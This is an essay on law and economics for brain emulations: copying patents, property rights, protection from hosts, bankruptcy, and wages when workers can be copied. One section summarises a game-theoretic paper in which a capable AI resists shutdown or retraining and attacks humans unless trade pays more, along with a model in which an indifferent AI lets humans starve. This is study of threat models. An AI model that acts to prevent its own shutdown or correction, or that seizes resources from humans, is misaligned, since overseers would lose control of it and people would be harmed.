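Patents on teaching methods would not help much. Such a patent would not restrict graduates, and one emulated graduate could be copied a million times without anyone using the method again. To be useful, a patent would have to cover copying the graduate. Congress barred patents on human organisms in 2011, but an emulation is probably not an organism, and the Supreme Court has already applied patent law to things that reproduce. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a farmer bought soybeans that carried a patented gene, planted them and saved seed from the crop. The court held that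 buying the beans gave him no right to make more, and it rejected his argument that the beans had copied themselves. Similarly, an emulation with a patented improvement could infringe the patent by copying itself.

Shulman expected such rights to raise great ethical and practical difficulties. One practical difficulty is that firms would be far more tempted to pirate emulations than software, because labour is a far larger part of most firms' costs. A trained copy would also be tempted to sell a duplicate of itself to a rival firm, because it would keep the whole price while every copy in the lineage would suffer the resulting fall in wages. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might have to restrict such sales to preserve the incentive to invest.

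A fee on new copies would do less harm than a right to forbid them. If whoever started a trained copy owed the laboratory $10,000 a year for five years, 1,000 copies would repay the $50 million (without interest) and leave half of the extra earnings to the emulations. The laboratory could sue for unpaid fees but could never stop a copy or remove the skill from its mind. The fee should expire well before the 20 years that patents last, because an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience that term as 2,000 years.

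### Should emulations own property?

Emulations can pay fees, debts and rent only if they can own money. One argument for letting AI systems own money rests entirely on human safety. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, which treats an AI system as its maker's property. The maker will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the maker's, and a capable system will want to prevent that. The table gives the payoffs the paper assumes.

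| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Threatening to punish the AI changes nothing, because it already expects the worst.

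A right not to be deleted would be fragile protection. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans could then exploit the AI but not destroy it. Peace then requires that the AI get more than 1,000 from obeying, or it would rebel, and that humans keep more than 3,000, or they would have no reason to exploit it. Both conditions can be met when the total is 5,000, but not if a successful attack is worth only 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, since every improvement for the AI comes at their expense.

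Trade is different because both sides gain. In the 2024 preprint of the article, Salib and Goldstein assume that each side earns 3 from every contract it honours. After 1,667 contracts, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns. It also needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, because otherwise the other side's offers would be little better than threats. Both sides now do better by keeping the peace, though they may still attack each other if neither trusts the other.

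Much of this applies to emulations even better than to AI. Salib and Goldstein have to argue at length that AI systems will have goals of their own, but a faithful copy of a person would resist being owned, just as people do. Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade reduces violence also comes from humans. They cite Indian cities where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

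Treating each side as a single player is less realistic. Salib and Goldstein defend it by arguing that copies with identical goals behave like one decision-maker if they can coordinate. But Ada, Bea and Cleo had different interests by Friday, and Anna's emulation has more in common with her husband than with most other emulations. A war between all humans and all emulations is therefore less likely than the model implies. Ordinary crimes and rebellions against particular owners are more likely, and property rights should reduce those too.

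The argument also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which is valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of contracts needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each contract is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. An emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed and trades with humans once a day waits nearly three subjective years between trades. If it discounts by 3% per subjective year, d is about 8%, and all its future trade with humans is worth less than 40. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger trades would raise this total, but very fast emulations would have less reason to keep the peace with slow humans.

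Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that was better at every task could still gain from hiring people if it was short of chips and needed the chips for more valuable work. If it was short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to let them starve. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) gives a more exact condition. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for humans would produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, and that humans need a share h of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. The AI gains from giving up that share only if the share it keeps, 1 − h, is greater than θ. If resources have become ten times as productive in human hands, h is a tenth, so the AI gains only if doing without people would cut its output by more than a tenth. Otherwise, an AI would give up that share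 only if humans could do it serious damage or it cared about them.

Emulations could stop needing humans in the same way. But they would start out caring about some humans, and in Mohseni's model enough care can make up for humans' lost bargaining power. Whether that care would survive competition among copies is a separate problem.

Property rights would also give emulations the means to copy themselves, since an emulation with savings can rent hardware and start a copy. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, because copies could quickly outnumber humans and might coordinate against them. Applying that limit to emulations would mean requiring a permit for copying, even from those that can pay for it. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any comprehensive right to privacy, and they think revoking AI rights in an emergency would be a less serious moral matter than revoking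 human rights. Both views are hard to defend for a mind that was recently a human being.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a stronger proposal, that an AI should own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. This seems right for an emulation's own data, since it would stop a desperate debtor from selling itself. Extending the right to hardware is more expensive. An emulation that can't mortgage its server will find it harder to borrow, and if every copy were entitled to a server at public expense, anyone could increase public spending by making more copies. Whoever starts a copy should therefore have to buy it a minimum amount of hardware before it first runs. The copy would then own that hardware, and no lender could take it.

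## Protecting emulations from those who run them

An emulation that owns its server still depends on whoever has the password. Sandberg observed that anybody with access to the system can erase or change an emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, write that the person in charge of a simulated world has "godlike powers" over the minds in it. That person can cause disasters, raise the dead, or go back to a save point and change the past. They conclude that the person also has a god's obligations. Even where the law treats emulations as persons, a host could assault one in private and then delete its memory of the assault.

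### What makes an emulation vulnerable

Chomanski uses the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Anna's emulation needs a running computer, only its host can provide one, and without a law or contract the host may switch it off at any time. Small children are in much the same position until they grow up, but an emulation could have an adult's mind and remain this dependent for as long as it exists.

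Adults also make themselves dependent on other people when they marry or board a plane. Chomanski answers that they choose this dependence, and that few people need their friends to stay alive.

Vrousalis defines vulnerability as all-or-nothing. Chomanski makes it a matter of degree by weakening the definition's conditions one at a time, and each change suggests a legal measure.

| Condition | How to weaken it | Legal measure | How a host might get round it |
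|---|---|---|---|
| The emulation lacks something it needs | Let it depend less on any one supplier | Hardware of its own, or a reserve fund | Cut off the power or the network |
| Only the host can supply it | Give it more hosts to choose from | A right to move | Keep a secret copy |
| The host may withhold it at will | Limit the host's discretion | A ban on editing or deleting without consent | Edit first and ask for consent afterwards |

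Extra hosts help only if they are independent. Fifty hosts that rent machines from the same cloud company could all fail at once. Chomanski notes that rival hosts that are hostile to each other may be even better, if one becomes more willing to help an emulation when another refuses.

### Balthasar and the genie

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask when anyone may create a being this vulnerable. Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen human embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will always have a device hidden in their body, and only Balthasar will have the remote control. With it, he could change the child's mood, intelligence or whole personality, or kill them instantly. If he refuses the offer, the embryo loses its chance.

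In the first version, everybody reliably does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept, and for the genie to make the offer without vetting him or checking on him later. In the second version, people are selfish and many of them enjoy causing pain. Both making the offer and accepting it would then be wrong, and appointing inspectors would not help because they would be just as cruel. In the real world, most people are self-interested and a few are saints or sadists, and Chomanski finds the answer there unclear.

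The child and the device are the same in each case, so the difference must come from how other people are likely to behave. Chomanski concludes that the main question is about institutions. Unlike Balthasar, who has to decide whether to take the control, the genie has to decide whether to set up a system in which anybody can hold one.

The first verdict is debatable. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. On that view, the child is wronged even if nobody ever uses the device. The dispute makes little difference to the law, because no real host is as dependable as the first Balthasar.

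### Competing protectors

The obvious safeguards are to license people who make emulations, monitor them, and punish those who abuse their position. Chomanski objects that the licensers, monitors and judges would be ordinary people too. If licences brought money or prestige, interest groups would try to control who got them. Ethics boards already review experiments on humans, but researchers still lack workable criteria for judging how well the boards protect people. Sandberg's suggestions, which include encrypted emulations and tamper-resistant hardware, also need honest people to enforce them. Voters could in principle hold officials to account, but most know little about ordinary policy and would probably know even less about how emulations are treated inside a server.

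Chomanski would rather rely on competition. Emulations that earned money could pay private agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if the service was poor. The agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each one would be a potential customer, and might find secret laboratories by their electricity use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes.

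This depends on emulations being able to leave, which is harder for software than for people. An emulation moves when the new host starts its saved state and the old host erases its own version. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive this kind of "teleportation", and that it need not be objectionable if the mind consents. But an old host that secretly kept the file could start it again, and that copy would find it had not escaped, while the copy at the new host would never know. A right to move should therefore oblige the old host to hand over or erase every saved state, and the penalty for keeping one should be far larger than the profit from a captive worker.

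A host could also remove an emulation's wish to leave. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind gives Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values, and someone with that aversion might never think of calling an agency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, as minimum standards, that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. A faithful emulation of a healthy adult starts with all these abilities, so it needs a rule that stops hosts from taking them away.

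If employers choose and pay the hosts, hosts may also compete to offer employers low prices and workers who don't complain. Private prisons compete for government contracts, and prisoners gain little from this. Chomanski's market in citizenship could develop as shipping has, where shipowners rather than sailors choose which country's flag a ship flies, and some countries have attracted owners with low taxes and light regulation. Chomanski sees a similar danger for emulated animals, that governments might narrow the definition of abuse to attract research, and is unsure how to prevent it. Ports have dealt with part of the problem in shipping by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones. A country could likewise refuse to buy work from any host that failed an inspection, wherever it was registered.

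An emulation whose wages barely cover its hardware can't pay a protection agency. Robert Nozick also argued in 1974 that competing agencies would tend to give way to one dominant agency in each area, because customers want the agency that wins disputes. That would bring back the monopoly that Chomanski hopes to avoid. Competition therefore looks more useful as an addition to public protection than as a replacement. A public authority could guarantee every emulation's right to leave, while private agencies offered further protection and sued the authority when it neglected its job.

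Emulated dogs and cats could not use this market, because they can't sign contracts or choose a country. Chomanski repeats the genie's offer with stray kittens and puppies that will die unless the genie finds them owners, and reaches the same verdicts. The American Animal Welfare Act is not an encouraging model for protecting them, because it leaves out farm animals, rats and mice, and some scholars think officials enforce the rest poorly. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of an abused animal emulation and keep part of the damages. These people would then profit from abuse and might even want more of it, so Chomanski imagines companies that insure the makers of emulations and try to limit such temptations. An insurer would probably demand records of how the animals were treated, which might do more good than the lawsuits.

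### The limits of consent

Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should put a mind to work without its informed consent if it can give it. But they warn that consent is "not reliably sufficient", even from minds as capable as an adult human's, partly because a host can engineer it. Emma's makers, for example, could design her to enjoy filing tax returns for no pay, and she would be sincere in telling customers that she likes the work.

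One suggested safeguard is to let an earlier saved state of the mind see the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. A host could get round this by making a series of small edits, each acceptable to the version just before it. After a year, the emulation could be someone the first version would have found appalling. The veto should therefore belong to the version saved before the host's first edit.

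Consent can fail to protect emulations even if the host edits nobody's mind. Suppose a host offers 16-hour days with no holidays, and 9,999 out of 10,000 people refuse. An employer of humans would get one worker and have to improve the offer. An employer of emulations could scan the one person who accepted and start a million copies, all of whom would genuinely agree. Employers who need many workers normally have to offer terms that suit fairly typical people, which gives workers some protection, but copying removes it. Bostrom and Shulman fear that the market would reward unusual compliance until one person's copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass".

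Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design AIs with specific motivations, but they oppose creating minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist. The quality of copied emulations' lives therefore matters as well as their consent. If their lives are good, the strongest complaint may come from the workers they undercut.

A law could set minimum conditions that nobody may waive. Hanson opposes most such rights in *Random Rights Are Bad*, comparing them to a law requiring every food truck to provide waiters and cloth napkins. The food trucks would close, and diners would have to eat at expensive restaurants. He argues that emulations will usually negotiate the terms of each new copy's life, so a compulsory right may mean that nobody starts the copy. He accepts that there are good reasons to stop anyone from forcing emulations into lives they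 didn't choose. A reader replied that a right takes no options away from emulations if they can waive it.

That reply is correct, but the compliant worker would waive every right, and so would each of its million copies. It seems best to have very few rights that an emulation cannot waive. The rights to complain to an outsider and to leave are good candidates, because they impose little burden when nobody uses them. An emulation could waive most other rights.

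### A protective service

Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder digital minds inside a computer, where nobody else would see it. They suggest that society may need an equivalent of child protective services for digital minds and must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run them, including private machines.

Child protection relies heavily on teachers, doctors and neighbours who notice that something is wrong. An emulation may never meet anyone whom its host has not approved, so a service that waited for reports would hear very little. It would need to make unannounced visits, talk to emulations without the host listening, and move them elsewhere if a court agreed. It would also need spare hardware, for the same reason that children's services need foster homes. (Inspectors might be digital themselves and forget everything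 except evidence of crimes, an idea for a later section.)

Chomanski is pessimistic about this model. Several studies of mandatory reporting and of investigations by child protective services found no effect on children's wellbeing, and there are anecdotes of officials abusing their power. Chomanski adds that parents usually love their children, whereas makers of emulations may not love the emulations they make. But most emulations would be adults who could describe what had happened to them, and the law could require digital hosts to keep records that families don't.

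Both kinds of evidence are easy to tamper with. After a visit on Tuesday, the host could restore Monday's state, and the emulation would forget the inspector and everything it had learned about its rights. The service should therefore store a copy of each emulation's state at every visit and compare it with the copy from the next visit, with strict limits on who may run the copies. George Dvorsky's list of rights for emulations, which Gizmodo published, includes full access to one's own source code. With that access, an emulation or an expert it trusted could look for unauthorised edits between visits.

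### Speed, storage and care

Sandberg argued that emulations need access to real-time interaction to enjoy human rights, because an emulation running slowly could not keep up with conversations or institutions. One running very fast would also be isolated, since humans would seem almost motionless to it. Sandberg also proposed "I/O rights" to communicate within the emulations' own community, and a right of contact with the physical world, on which their virtual world depends.

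Hanson replies that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. If human speed costs $50,000 a year, a thousandth of that speed costs $50. A law requiring human speed would raise that cost a thousandfold, and far fewer people would start emulations. He also thinks Sandberg's reasoning would forbid humans to live in remote places. Another reader answers that it would forbid only forcing them to live there.

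A narrower right would meet much of Hanson's objection. Every emulation could be entitled to one hour a month at human speed, with access to outside communication. This would cost about $70 a year. An hour is too little for a social life, but it is enough to call a lawyer or compare hosts, which an emulation needs to be able to do to use its right to leave.

The argument for storing emulations rather than deleting them is that deletion harms them. *Against Coercion* proposes making it a crime to delete a digital agent. Alexander and Simon mention, without endorsing the idea, that the right to continuity of existence they discuss might include a right to energy. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of today's most advanced AI systems save each system's state when a run ends, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on storage may be reasonable.

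That percentage may be too low for emulations. If storage costs $50 a year and savings earn 2% above inflation, storing one emulation forever requires a fund of $2,500. A host that set aside 0.1% of a $50,000 running cost each year would need about 35 years to build it. Collecting the money before the emulation first runs would be safer. In a similar case in the 1970s, nine bodies frozen in the hope of reviving them thawed in a vault in Chatsworth, California, after the cryonics society that looked after them ran short of money.

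The law would also have to specify how recent a saved state must be. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. She has lost something, but perhaps not much more than a person with amnesia. If her last backup dated from when she was five years old, the accident would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel also asks whether the public should pay for poorer people's backups. He argues that a villain who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup.

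Storing an emulation is a poor substitute for running it, because an emulation that nobody ever wakes has no more experiences than a deleted one. BioEdge therefore asks whether emulations might demand a right "to be run from time to time". This matters most for the damaged emulations that early scans might produce. Sandberg told Live Science that "we have a duty to take care of" them, but was unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. A better version would be a second person, and the first would still need care. Whoever started the damaged emulation should pay for that care, which would also discourage hasty first runs.

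Distress in an emulation might be treated by restoring an earlier state. Schwitzgebel describes a depressed Shriya who ends her life so that a version from before the depression can try again, and asks whether this is suicide. If she chooses it freely and the depressed state stays in storage, somebody could still revive and treat that version later. A host should not be allowed to make the choice for her, because it could then mistreat its workers and restore them all to the previous week, erasing their memories and the evidence of the mistreatment.

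### When a host goes bankrupt

Suppose a host fails with 10,000 emulations on its machines. Running each one at human speed costs $50,000 a year, or about $1.4 million a day for all of them. The host has $20 million in cash, enough for just under 15 days, and a bank has a claim on the servers.

American bankruptcy law has rules for hospitals and nursing homes that close. The trustee must make reasonable efforts to move patients to a similar institution nearby, and the cost comes out of the estate before ordinary creditors get anything. Medical records have much weaker protection. If there is no money to store them, the trustee can give a year's notice and eventually destroy those that nobody claims or accepts. An emulation resembles both a patient and a record, so if a bankrupt firm held 10,000 emulations, a judge who wrongly treated them as records could authorise their deletion.

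Running the emulations slowly would give the trustee more time. At a hundredth of human speed, the $20 million in cash would last four years, though to the emulations it would still feel like 15 days. If other hosts could take 500 emulations a month, moving everyone would take 20 months. Running each emulation at human speed until it moved would cost about $440 million. At 1/22 of human speed, the $20 million would just cover the move, and the wait would feel like four weeks to the last to leave. Pausing everyone would be cheaper still, but nobody can ask a paused emulation whether it accepts a new host.

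Quarantine fits best here of the precedents that Alexander and Simon give for suspending a mind, because these emulations have done nothing wrong. They could still lose their jobs during a 20-month slowdown and then be unable to pay a new host. Those who can cover their own costs should be free to stay at human speed.

The bank will want its servers back long before then. A court can delay repossession for a while, but a lender that expects long delays will charge hosts more. If each emulation owned its own hardware, the bank would have no claim on it, and the trustee would have to pay only for power, premises and staff.

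Other hosts will probably take the best-paid workers first. Suppose 300 emulations are left at the end, most of them damaged or deep in debt. Storing them permanently would cost $750,000, which the host no longer has. Since 2017, international rules have required shipowners to carry insurance or similar security for sailors they abandon, including up to four months' unpaid wages and the journey home. The law could similarly require a host to deposit a month's running costs and the $2,500 storage fund for each emulation before starting it. For 10,000 emulations, this would be about $67 million, or 13% of a year's running costs. An independent trust should hold the money where the host's creditors can't reach it. The trust could also wake each of the 300 for one day a year, at $137 each, and ask whether they wanted to go on waiting.

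## Work and wages when workers can be copied

Storage funds, protection agencies and spare hardware all cost money, and most emulations would have to earn it. Robin Hanson's best-known argument is that competition among copies would push their pay down to a subsistence wage, which for an emulation is just enough to cover the hardware, energy and bandwidth it needs to keep running.

### Why pay would fall

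In 1994, Hanson assumed that AI would be so hard to build that human intelligence would stay valuable. An emulation could then do a person's job, and its copies would need no childhood or schooling, so the supply of trained workers could grow as fast as factories made computers, if someone wanted the copies. Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer. If the law allows it, she keeps agreeing to new copies of herself, funded with borrowed money, until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest wage she would accept for a copy.

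The outcome is the same even if most lawyers refuse to do this, as long as the few who accept are still too numerous to agree to hold back. Employers hire whoever is cheapest, so copies of one woman soon make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once technicians have scanned 1,000 people who can compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says a job pays the cost of running an emulation, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and is spread over a million copies, each copy's share is $1.

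Talented workers would also stop earning more than others, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. In a passage of the book that Econlib reprints, Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors as a result. He assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Copies might find it easier than strangers to organise, and Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make. But that would keep pay up only until another family learned to do the job as well.

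Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about humans in 1798, but rich countries have proved him wrong for two centuries because their economies grew faster than their populations. This is much easier when each new worker takes two decades to raise.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one million emulations do all the work in a small economy. Each earns $100,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run. The wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so n million workers would each earn $100,000/√n a year.

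The first extra copy earns about $90,000 more than it costs, so someone starts it, and more copies follow. As they do, the wage falls to $50,000 at 4 million workers, $20,000 at 25 million and $10,000 at 100 million. Copying stops there because another emulation would not earn enough to cover its hardware.

The square root comes from a standard formula for output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses it to make the same argument about AI workers. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. If a and b are both one half, workers receive half of all output and the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and land, receive the other half.

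In the example, copying raises total output from $200 billion to $2 trillion. The owners' half grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The workers together also earn $1 trillion, but they spend all of it on staying switched on.

This is why Hanson says that nearly everyone could gain. Each of the original million workers loses $90,000 in wages. If they owned all the capital equally, each would gain $900,000 from it, so a worker with a tenth of an equal share would break even. A worker with no shares would lose nine-tenths of their income. Hanson therefore advises people to move their wealth out of wages and into other assets well before emulations arrive, but this does little for people who have no wealth.

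Economic growth would raise emulations' wages only until copying caught up. If the economy had four times as much capital, the wage would double for any given number of workers, but copying would then resume until there were 400 million emulations, each earning $10,000 again. Epoch AI thinks that innovation could keep wages up for many years after advanced AI arrives, though not forever, because there are physical limits to how productive technology can become. For emulations, that would depend on whether innovation could outpace copying.

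"Near subsistence" also covers a wide range of wages. If the wage were four times the running cost, which is still within Hanson's estimate, emulations would earn $40,000 and there would be only 6.25 million of them. A minimum wage of $20,000 would then have no effect.

### Minimum wages, taxes, permits and ownership

Suppose wages would otherwise fall to $10,000. A minimum wage of $20,000 limits the workforce to 25 million, because employers would not hire more workers at that wage. A yearly tax of $10,000 per emulation sets the same limit, because each emulation has to earn $20,000 to cover its costs. A law that allows only 25 million copying permits also sets this limit.

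| Rule | Emulations | Wage | Running costs | Owners of capital | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1 million | $100,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $90 billion to the emulations |
| Free copying | 100 million | $10,000 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | nothing |
| Minimum wage of $20,000 | 25 million | $20,000 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion to the emulations |
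| Tax of $10,000 | 25 million | $20,000 before tax | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion to the government |
| 25 million permits | 25 million | $20,000 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion to whoever gets the permits first |

Compared with free copying, each of these three measures costs the owners of capital $500 billion. Half of that goes to someone else, and the other half is lost because the missing 75 million emulations would have produced more than they cost. But all three measures are far better than a ban on copying. After running costs, the economy produces $750 billion with any of them and $190 billion with a ban.

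A **minimum wage** of $20,000 a year would leave each working emulation $10,000 after running costs, but it needs to be paired with some limit on copying. Otherwise people would start copies in the hope of finding work. If 50 million emulations shared 25 million jobs, average pay would be $10,000, just enough to cover running costs. Marginal Revolution makes a similar point about tips for Uber drivers, which attract more drivers until take-home pay is back where it started. The queue of emulations waiting for work could be even longer, since an unemployed one could pause itself at almost no cost.

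A **tax** leaves each emulation with $10,000, the same as under free copying. Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, but remarked that, if each copy counts separately, such a tax takes from poor people and gives to richer ones. That isn't quite right in the example, because the tax comes out of capital owners' profits and leaves existing emulations no poorer. The emulations who lose are the ones that are never started. The government collects $250 billion, which it could spend on public support.

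Permits can work like either a minimum wage or a tax, depending on who gets them. If the government rents them out at the market price of $10,000 a year, it raises the same $250 billion. If it gives 25 permits to each of the original million emulations, each gets income worth $250,000 a year, mostly from renting permits to its own copies. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, suggests an annual quota, growing with the economy, on how many groups of copies could become independent of their lineage. Each lineage would have to support its own members.

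**Ownership of hardware** does not limit copying by itself. Hanson estimates that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, so one that owned its machine would keep about $5,000 of a $10,000 wage. But someone has to buy the machine. If the copy must repay the price, it is as poor as one that rents until it has done so. If the buyer can't demand repayment, few investors will start copies, and requiring ownership becomes another limit on copying.

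Shares in the rest of the economy would be worth more. If the 100 million emulations owned all the capital, each would receive $10,000 on top of its wage. Each would then have the same income as under the minimum wage, but four times as many emulations would be alive. This ownership would be hard to maintain, because a new copy would have no shares unless someone gave it some.

### Hanson and Hughes

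The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Much of the exchange, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), is about whether Hanson was recommending this future or only predicting it. Hanson denied opposing regulation and said he had analysed a world with little of it because economists usually start there.

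Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whom the law should help. Hughes favoured limits on copying, a 50-hour week, and a rule giving emulations at least 30% of their computing time for themselves. Hanson replied that wages could rise far above running costs only if most of the possible emulations never existed. Hughes accepted this, and said that people who might exist have no rights. Hanson thinks that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good deed, and is grateful that others did it for him. Economics can't settle that disagreement. In the example, Hanson would see the absence of the 75 million emulations who were never created as a serious loss, while Hughes would count only the 25 million who exist.

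Hughes's leisure rule is better than Hanson's reply suggests. If emulations may work only 70% of the time, the equivalent of one full-time worker costs about $14,300. At that price, employers in the example would buy the labour of 49 million full-time workers, which would take 70 million emulations to supply. Each emulation would still earn only $10,000, but would have 30% of its time free. Far more emulations would exist than under the minimum wage, and competition from extra copies could not take away their leisure.

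Hughes also wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, and Hanson asked who would count as poor. A million copies with $10,000 each are poor individually but rich as a lineage. A human with $20,000 has more money than any one of them but might still be worse off, since humans cost more to keep alive. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, because they would soon diverge. Hughes admitted that the question was hard, but thought one could want a roughly equal society without settling it first.

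Hanson and Shulman agree that a minimum wage for emulations would be hard to enforce. Hanson imagines that the hardware to run one emulation costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An emulation called John Smith needs 10,000 workers, who would cost him $1 million a year if he obeyed the law. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies probably wouldn't report him. To enforce the wage, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, and no country could be allowed to become a "free wage zone". Shulman adds that a country without such rules might grow fast enough to overpower those that kept them.

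Hanson doubted that regulators could hold wages above ten times their natural level. By that standard, doubling them from $10,000 to $20,000 looks fairly modest.

### Would a minimum wage lead to slavery?

Hanson also objects that high wages could give employers a reason to enslave workers. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom. Krugman argues that enslaving someone is pointless unless a free worker would cost much more than a slave's food, clothing and housing. By 1300 western Europe was so crowded that wages were close to that level, and serfdom had gradually disappeared. In the 16th century gunpowder opened the steppes to Russian settlers. Land became plentiful and workers scarce, so landowners bound the peasants to the land to avoid paying them more.

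Hanson concludes that if an emulation costs $10 a year to create and earns $100, many people will be tempted to run captives on hidden computers. He thinks letting wages fall would prevent this more reliably than searching for the computers. In the example, a firm with 10,000 captives would save $100 million a year under the minimum wage and nothing under free copying.

Taxes and permits would create the same temptation, because they also keep pay above running costs, but a tax would at least stop the temptation from growing. If running costs fell from $10,000 to $2,000, a captive would save its owner $18,000 a year under the minimum wage or the permits. Under the tax, the saving would still be only $10,000, because the wage would fall to $12,000 as the workforce grew to about 69 million.

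But low wages don't remove every reason for slavery. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that if the threat of torture makes emulations work harder, competition will favour using that threat even when wages are at subsistence. If a captive could be frightened into producing a fifth more than a free worker, its owner would gain $2,000 a year in the example. Another reader thought an emulation is already a slave, whatever it earns, if its host will delete it for not working.

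Human wages in rich countries are far above the cost of food and shelter, yet slavery there is illegal and fairly rare. This suggests enforcement can work despite that gap, though a captive on a server is much easier to hide than a captive on a farm. Hanson's argument is a good reason to pay for inspections along with any minimum wage, but it seems a weak reason to keep everyone poor.

### Life on a subsistence wage

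Hanson notes that nearly all animals, and most humans until a few centuries ago, have lived at subsistence. He argues that emulations would have much easier lives, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib (2016). They need never be hungry, sick, dirty or in pain. Their work would mostly be at least modestly interesting, their entertainment would be excellent, and they could retire indefinitely at a slow speed. Poverty would also carry less shame because almost everyone around them would be poor. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of Hanson's book suggests that emulations could just as plausibly be called rich people with high living expenses.

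Caplan finds the appeal to history worse than useless, because parents who learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage would not feel better on hearing that most animals had lived at subsistence. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. This is good evidence against nostalgia, but weaker evidence about emulations, who would avoid much of what makes human poverty miserable.

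Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't use pain to make emulations work. Hanson argues in the book that modern employers hardly ever use it, so it probably doesn't help with skilled work. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because their staff would quit, and that fear of execution motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists very effectively. In a later exchange, Caplan predicts that most emulations would be "effectively slaves" because neither the public nor the law would see them as human. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether emulations could leave, which would make Hanson's comfortable workers more plausible than Caplan's terrified ones.

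Even free emulations would have little security. Suppose a 10% rise in the price of energy adds $500 to each emulation's annual costs. In the free-copying example, the economy can then support only about 91 million emulations, and about 9 million have to pause, slow down or end. With the minimum wage, each could pay the extra $500 out of its surplus. A life at subsistence might be pleasant on most days, but it would be hard to recommend because a small change in prices could end it.

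Hanson expects the emulations themselves to disagree, because the people who agreed to be copied would be those who valued life even when it was hard. That may be true, but it raises the question of how competition would change their values.

### If AI comes first

Hanson's argument depends on emulations being the cheapest workers who can do a human's job. *The Age of Em* assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. Hanson told io9 that experienced researchers typically thought their own areas of AI had moved 5–10% of the way to human level in 20 years, which implied another two to four centuries to get there.

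Recent evidence counts against that forecast. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people about an hour. The length of task that the best models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. Nobody has emulated even a mouse brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) says it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a human brain before AGI arrives.

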